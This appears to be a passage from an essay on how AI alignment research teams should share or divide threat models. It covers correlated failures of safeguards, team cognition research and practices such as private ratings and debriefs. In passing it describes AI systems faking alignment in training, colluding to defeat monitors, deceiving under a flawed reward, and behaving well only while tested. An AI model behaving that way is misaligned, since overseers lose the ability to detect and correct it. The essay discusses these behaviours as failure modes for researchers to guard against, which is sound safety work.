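Many developers plan to use defense in depth, which means using several safeguards at once so that if one fails another may still work. Dung and Mai show how much this depends on the safeguards failing independently. If ten safeguards each have a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10 percent if they always fail together.

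Partial overlap can be nearly as harmful as complete overlap. If two safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 1 percent of the time. Now suppose a condition that defeats both occurs 8 percent of the time, and each otherwise fails independently about 2.2 percent of the time. Each safeguard still fails 10 percent of the time overall, but both fail together about 8 percent of the time.

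Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The table shows five of the techniques:

- Human feedback: people rate a system's outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- AI feedback: another AI system does the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable system.
- Debate: two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
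- Representation engineering: researchers find and alter the internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty.

"Yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
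| Systems start pretending to be aligned early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehavior | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lessons from alignment training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

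The first three techniques share five of the seven weaknesses, so combining them adds much less protection than you would expect from three techniques. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness. The two techniques not shown, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, have fewer weaknesses, but developers may be unwilling to accept the trade-offs they require. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems and uses the results to train a stronger one.

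Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies more on reasoning than on experiments. Their table and text also conflict in places. For example, they treat iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

Their argument is about techniques, and they do not study what researchers believe. The idea that a team with similar beliefs will choose safeguards with similar weaknesses is an inference. For example, a team that defines deception as making false statements might train its system not to make them and add a monitor to catch any that remain. Neither safeguard would stop statements that are true but misleading.

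Google DeepMind's plan provides some support for the inference, because a shared assumption guided its choice of techniques. Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they focus mainly on safeguards that developers can easily add to current training methods. Dung and Mai attribute most of the overlap among the first three techniques to those methods. But the plan also includes interpretability, and it adds monitoring and limits on what a system can access, which Dung and Mai leave out of their comparison.

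The overlap could also have causes other than similar beliefs. The three techniques that share the most weaknesses are also cheap and work with the systems companies already build. A team whose members had very different threat models might still choose all three if it had a small budget and a close deadline.

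## What an alignment team should share and what it should leave open

A team whose members fear different dangers can still build safeguards that fail together, so besides encouraging disagreement, a research leader has to decide what members should agree on and how to divide their time. The two simplest options are to adopt one threat model or to keep several.

### The case for one threat model

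Projects are more likely to build on each other when the team shares one threat model. Suppose everyone accepts C's account, in which the training reward teaches a system to deceive. One researcher can build a set of deceptive systems, a second can use them to test changes to the reward, and a third can look inside them for signs of planning. If each had a different danger in mind, the second might discover that the first one's systems weren't deceptive in the way the tests required.

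The anesthesia study by Burtscher and colleagues suggests that a shared threat model should also make review easier. A reviewer who shares the author's threat model can focus on whether the experiment works rather than whether it was worth running.

New staff would have only one account to learn, and learning it would probably leave them better informed. In March's simulation, the organization's official beliefs were consistently more accurate than the average member's, so individuals gained by adopting them quickly. This later hurt the organization, because it had fewer unusual beliefs to learn from.

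These benefits are plausible, but they are extrapolations. The studies linking similar mental models to better performance did not compare research teams that had one threat model with teams that had several.

### The case for several

Nobody knows which danger is real, so a team that works on only one threat model may produce nothing useful. The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, showed how sensible individuals can all end up working on the same theory without meaning to. *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor* summarizes one of his imagined cases, in which chemists in 1787 must choose between the old phlogiston theory of burning and Lavoisier's new one. An experiment shifts the support to 0.49 for phlogiston and 0.51 for Lavoisier's theory. Every chemist who follows the evidence now switches to Lavoisier's theory, and work on phlogiston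 stops, although the evidence barely favors the new theory. The community would do better to keep some chemists on each theory.

Kitcher separates what people believe from what they work on. A team could agree completely about the probabilities and still vary its projects by assigning someone to the less likely threat model, though people may work less hard on an idea they think is wrong.

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) describes how early evidence about the cause of peptic ulcers persuaded much of the medical community, and research into a bacterial cause nearly disappeared. Bacteria turned out to be a major cause. The case shows that a field can settle too early, but people remember it because the neglected idea was right, and they rarely tell stories about ideas that deserved to be neglected.

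Simulations support using a variety of research strategies, but they don't show how much variety a team needs. In *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (2018), populations of scientists with one dominant research strategy tended to do poorly on at least one measure of good science, while a mixture of four strategies offset the weaknesses of each. The paper compares this to a diversified investment portfolio, but takes no position on which kind of diversity is best, or how much. *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) argues that another influential simulation did not show any benefit from dividing the work, and that deliberately seeking novel approaches need not be the best strategy.

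*Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) followed physicists' careers and found that those with more diverse knowledge and collaborators changed research areas more. It concludes that a varied portfolio is reasonable when the future is uncertain, but that enforcing variety in stable conditions can misdirect effort. Alignment research looks much more like the uncertain case. Still, scientists who change research areas more don't necessarily make better discoveries.

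March adds that several independent projects may have a lower average result than one coordinated project but can have a better chance of producing something exceptional, because their results vary more. This is an advantage if the field needs one outstanding idea, but the coordinated project's reliability may be worth more if the field mainly needs to avoid a very bad result.

### Dividing ten researchers

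Suppose a team of ten people gives three threat models probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Exactly one is right, and only work on that one will be useful. The team can assign everyone to the first threat model or split five, three and two across all three.

Suppose first that a project's output grows with the square root of the number of people on it, so four people produce twice as much as one. Each project's expected useful output is its output multiplied by the probability that its threat model is right, and the total is the sum across projects.

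| Plan | Output grows with the square root of numbers | Output grows in proportion to numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All ten on the first | 0.5 × √10 = 1.58 | 0.5 × 10 = 5.0 |
| Five, three and two | 0.5 × √5 + 0.3 × √3 + 0.2 × √2 = 1.92 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.8 |

If output grows with the square root of the number of people on each threat model, splitting the team is better unless the loss of coordination reduces its output by more than about 18 percent (1.58/1.92 = 0.82). If output is proportional to the number of people, concentrating is clearly better even when splitting causes no loss of coordination, because the tenth person on the most likely threat model is as productive as the first.

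The answer therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish. In the square-root case, doubling the number of people on a project raises its output by 41 percent. The two plans are equally good when doubling raises it by about 63 percent. No one appears to have published measurements of this for alignment teams. Returns probably diminish quickly when people are looking for ideas on a narrow question, since the first few people will try the obvious ones. They may diminish slowly, or even increase at first, when the team is building software too large for two people to finish.

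The exact split matters much less. With square roots, the best division is seven, two and one, which gives 1.95, hardly better than 1.92.

Other teams' work can matter more. Suppose 90 researchers elsewhere already work on the first threat model and nobody works on the second. If all their work counts as one large project, adding this team's ten people to it raises expected output by only 0.26 (0.5 × (√100 − √90)). Putting all ten on the second threat model adds 0.95 (0.3 × √10). So a team can reasonably share one threat model, and get the coordination benefits, if it chooses one the rest of the field has neglected.

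The example ignores that the true danger may not be on the list and that work on one threat model may help with another. It also assumes that people can move freely between projects. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation* found that the effort of learning a new area shapes where physicists move, and *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) discusses the practical difficulty of moving scientists from one method to another. A team that wants to divide its people differently may have to wait until it next hires.

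### Agreeing on how to work

A middle answer is for the team to agree on how to work and leave beliefs about the danger from AI open. Members would share terms, methods, standards of evidence, goals and roles. They would also know who believes what, which extends transactive memory from expertise to opinions.

Research on goals gives this answer some new support. Grote and Kozlowski report a meta-analysis by Kleingeld and colleagues (2011) in which groups with specific, difficult goals outperformed groups with nonspecific ones by 0.80 standard deviations (d = 0.80). Two people with different threat models can both accept the goal of finishing a test for deception by June.

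The same review cites a 2009 meta-analysis in which information sharing had a corrected correlation of 0.42 with team performance, and 0.50 when members had to combine facts that were each known to only one member. This is a reason for members to tell each other how their views differ. The table shows the closest evidence for each part of the middle answer.

| Part of the answer | Closest evidence | Why applying it here is an extrapolation |
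|---|---|---|
| Share terms | Blettner's companies tended to find more opportunities when leaders shared concepts but not causal beliefs | Nine software companies, and no experiment |
| Share methods and standards of evidence | Hong and Page's problem solvers agree on which solution is better; Zollman's scientists agree on how to read a result | The models assume this agreement and do not test it |
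| Share goals | Specific, difficult goals improve group performance | Research goals are harder to specify |
| Share an understanding of roles | In experiments by Marks and colleagues, similar models of how the team interacts went with better performance through coordination | Neither experiment studied research |
| Know who believes what | Teams with stronger transactive memory tend to perform better | The studies cover expertise, not opinions |
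| Let beliefs about the danger differ | Teams in a hidden-profile experiment decided better when their initial preferences differed | The experiment had a known right answer |

Each part has some support, but nobody appears to have tested the whole combination. It could also be harder than it sounds, because the things a team shares can favor one threat model. Defining deception as false statements does this, and a standard of evidence can too. If the team agrees that a system is safe once it passes a thousand tests, it has in effect rejected the threat model in which the system recognizes tests and behaves well until they end.

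The team can reduce this problem by agreeing on a standard that refers to every threat model under consideration, such as a list of each model's predictions written before an experiment. A and C could accept this standard without agreeing about the danger.

A team whose members disagree would still have to choose an experiment. It could commit to a plan for, say, six months and record who would have chosen differently and why. Members would then coordinate around the plan without having to pretend they were convinced.

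Anthropic's 2025 *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* presents several lines of work side by side. The company's Alignment Science team asked members to describe open problems or research directions they thought were important, and only then sorted the answers into broad categories. The post does not say whether members wrote independently.

The list has a common purpose, which is to reduce the risk of catastrophes such as mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control. It also has a common vocabulary, which distinguishes three reasons for thinking an AI system won't cause a catastrophe: it isn't capable of it, it is aligned well enough not to, or safeguards would stop it even if it tried. Researchers who disagree about which reason will hold can use these terms to explain their disagreement.

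The invented researchers would all find something to work on:

- A and B, who worry about output monitoring, could study how one AI system can check another's inputs and outputs. The list warns that the monitor may fail in exactly the cases where the other system is behaving maliciously, for instance because the two are colluding.
- C, who worries about the training reward, could study what happens when the reward contains systematic errors. The list compares this to a student who learns to write answers that a less intelligent teacher will mark as correct, even when the student knows they are flawed.
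- C could also study a system's internal workings to see whether it gives good answers for the right reasons.

The list resembles the middle answer only in part. Anthropic calls it a "tasting menu" and says it is neither comprehensive nor a list of the team's current work. Many entries are directions the team wants to see progress in but lacks the capacity to pursue. Readers therefore cannot tell from the list how the team divides its researchers, how much its members disagree, or whether keeping several directions open has led to better research.

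### Private ratings before discussion

The easiest way to find out what a team believes is to ask each member separately before they discuss it. Each person could complete paired ratings and give a probability for each threat model. The DeepMind team's record of its members' opinions is a simpler version of this.

The support for this practice is indirect. Private answers can't be influenced by whoever speaks first, which avoids the problem in the marble example. They also reveal differences in initial preferences that a discussion might hide. Neither finding shows that filling in ratings improves research.

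The team should repeat the exercise as it grows, because new members change the results and specialists' models can diverge, as they did in the software teams that Levesque and colleagues studied. A team of twelve has 66 pairs to compare, so it helps to look for clusters as well as individual differences.

The ratings may be noise. To check, members could rate the same pairs again a week later, before any discussion. If one person's two sets of ratings differ as much as two colleagues' ratings do, the differences between colleagues are weak evidence that they disagree.

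The list of concepts may also leave out the important one, so each person should be able to add to it. A warning sign would be members repeatedly raising concerns that don't fit any concept on the list. If ratings converge after every meeting but nobody can name the argument that changed their mind, people are probably conforming.

### Concept maps

Ratings reveal differences, but a team may need help discussing them. *The Effect of a Concept Mapping Intervention on Shared Cognition* (Santos, Uitdewilligen and colleagues, 2021) tested a 20-minute exercise with 44 three-person teams of undergraduates. The members of each team played a fire commander, a police officer and a chemical expert, and had to combine their information to limit the damage from simulated fires.

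After the second of six scenarios, 23 of the teams made a concept map. Each member wrote up to five important actions or pieces of information on sticky notes and explained them to the others. The team then discussed how the ideas were related, arranged them on a board and rated the strength of each link. In the other 21 teams, each member solved a crossword puzzle alone.

The exercise made members' task models more similar and more accurate. It also improved their knowledge of who was expert in what, which averaged 5.59 in the mapping teams and 5.18 in the others.

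From the fourth scenario on, the teams no longer had enough resources to put out every fire, so they had to set priorities. Mapping helped teams recover from the initial drop in performance, but did not make that drop smaller. The published coefficients imply that the mapping teams' costs then fell by about 660 points per scenario, while the other teams' costs rose by about 690. Average costs in these scenarios were about 16,500, so the difference was modest but useful for 20 minutes' work.

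Santos and colleagues found that mapping helped recovery only when it led to highly accurate task models. This result is tentative because it came from an unplanned analysis, but it matters most here because an alignment team can't tell whether a map of AI risk is accurate. A persuasive map could make everyone more confident in a mistake.

The experiment can't separate the benefits of accuracy and similarity. The two scores correlated at between 0.88 and 0.95 in every scenario, probably because teams that agreed had mostly agreed on the right answer. Members of the mapping teams talked to each other while the others worked alone on a crossword, so an ordinary conversation might have helped just as much. Santos and colleagues also acknowledge that the puzzle may have disrupted the teams that did it.

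An alignment team should probably change the exercise, for example by having members draw and keep their own maps before building a joint map that marks disputed links instead of settling them. The experiment did not test this version. The exercise is suppressing disagreement if the joint map always looks like the most senior member's own map, or if disputed links disappear without new evidence.

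### Debriefs

After an experiment or project, a team can hold a debrief to compare what members expected with what happened. Grote and Kozlowski report a 2021 meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur, which covered 61 articles, 915 teams and 3,499 participants. Debriefs had an average effect of d = 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.63 to 0.95). If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average outcome with a debrief is better than about 79 percent of outcomes without one.

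An effect of 0.79 standard deviations is large, but it combines attitudes, knowledge, teamwork and performance, so a debrief won't necessarily improve research results by that much. The effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.83. If they follow a bell curve, about one in six is below zero, although some of this variation is due to chance.

QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary of the same meta-analysis for child welfare agencies, reports that debriefs work best when people consult an objective record, such as a video, rather than relying only on memory. Debriefs about a team's performance are more effective when the team leads them. Less structured debriefs can work too, so a research group does not need an elaborate procedure.

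Most of the rigorous studies took place in training, where an exercise ends and everyone can see how it went. *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review*, a student thesis, tried debriefs with discussion groups in undergraduate psychology courses over a semester and found that the debriefs did not improve performance overall. A research group may resemble these students more than it resembles soldiers after a navigation exercise, because neither the group nor the students get a clear result soon after each discussion.

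The objective record for a research debrief should include the predictions members wrote down beforehand. The debrief can still fail if the team explains every result with its favorite threat model. The sign would be that, over a series of debriefs, members blame poor monitoring for every surprise and no one changes their probabilities or plans.

### Team training

Training can teach members how to work together without telling them what to believe. Grote and Kozlowski report a 2008 meta-analysis in which team training had correlations of 0.42 with team cognition, 0.44 with process and 0.39 with performance, after correction for measurement error. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.42 corresponds to a d of about 0.93. Because of the correction, this d is not directly comparable with the figure for debriefs.

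A later meta-analysis by McEwan and colleagues (2017) of controlled studies found that training had an average effect on teamwork of d = 0.68. About 94 percent of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the choice of training matters a great deal. An alignment team can't use the average to decide which course to take. The correlation with team cognition also doesn't show whether training made members' models more accurate or only more alike.

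An alignment team could practice tasks that all its researchers need to do, whatever their threat model, such as reviewing an experiment, handing over unfinished work or finding the right colleague to ask. It could borrow from perturbation training by occasionally making the usual reviewer unavailable.

People may enjoy the training and then carry on as before. The faculty workshop described by the National Academies increased trust but not clarity about roles, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem. The team should instead check whether questions reach the right person sooner and whether reviewers find more errors. Training can also teach a threat model by accident, for example if every practice case is about output monitoring. If members rate the danger more similarly after a course on reviewing code, the practice cases are probably the reason.

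### Recording newcomers' views

New staff bring disagreement that a team can easily waste. In March's simulation, recruits know less on average than the people they replace, but less of what they know is already part of the organization's official beliefs. The organization benefits from the occasional newcomer who is right where those beliefs are wrong, provided it learns from the newcomer before he or she conforms.

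Newcomers become more valuable when the world changes. In one version of the simulation, each fact had a 2 percent chance of reversing each period. With no turnover, the organization's knowledge rose at first, then fell until it was no better than chance, because everyone had come to agree and could learn nothing from each other. When each member had a 10 percent chance of being replaced each period, the organization's knowledge stayed at a moderate level.

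An alignment team could therefore ask new staff to complete the private ratings, and to write a page on what they think the main danger is, before they read the team's documents. The team would discuss the answers with them after about a month and ask for new ratings after six months. March's model supports this reasoning, but it is only a simulation, and nobody appears to have tested the practice in a research group.

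The team should not leave newcomers to bear the disadvantages of conforming slowly. In the simulation, slow learners helped fast learners more than themselves, so no individual had a personal reason to learn slowly. A new researcher who wants to keep the job has even less reason to disagree with the team's leader. The team can make disagreement easier by treating the written page as part of the job and by basing people's influence on their record. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* recommends choosing an organization's decision-makers by performance, not seniority, and using their more recent performance when conditions change quickly. An alignment team could use scored forecasts to judge performance, though only for near-term events.

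The practice can fail at the hiring stage. March notes that turnover contributes much less if an organization hires people whose beliefs are already close to its own, which is a particular risk in alignment, where candidates have often read the same essays. If new recruits' first ratings match the team's average about as closely as those of long-serving members, the team should look at how it hires. If the recruits' ratings differ at first but match six months later, and the team's have not changed, only the newcomers have learned.
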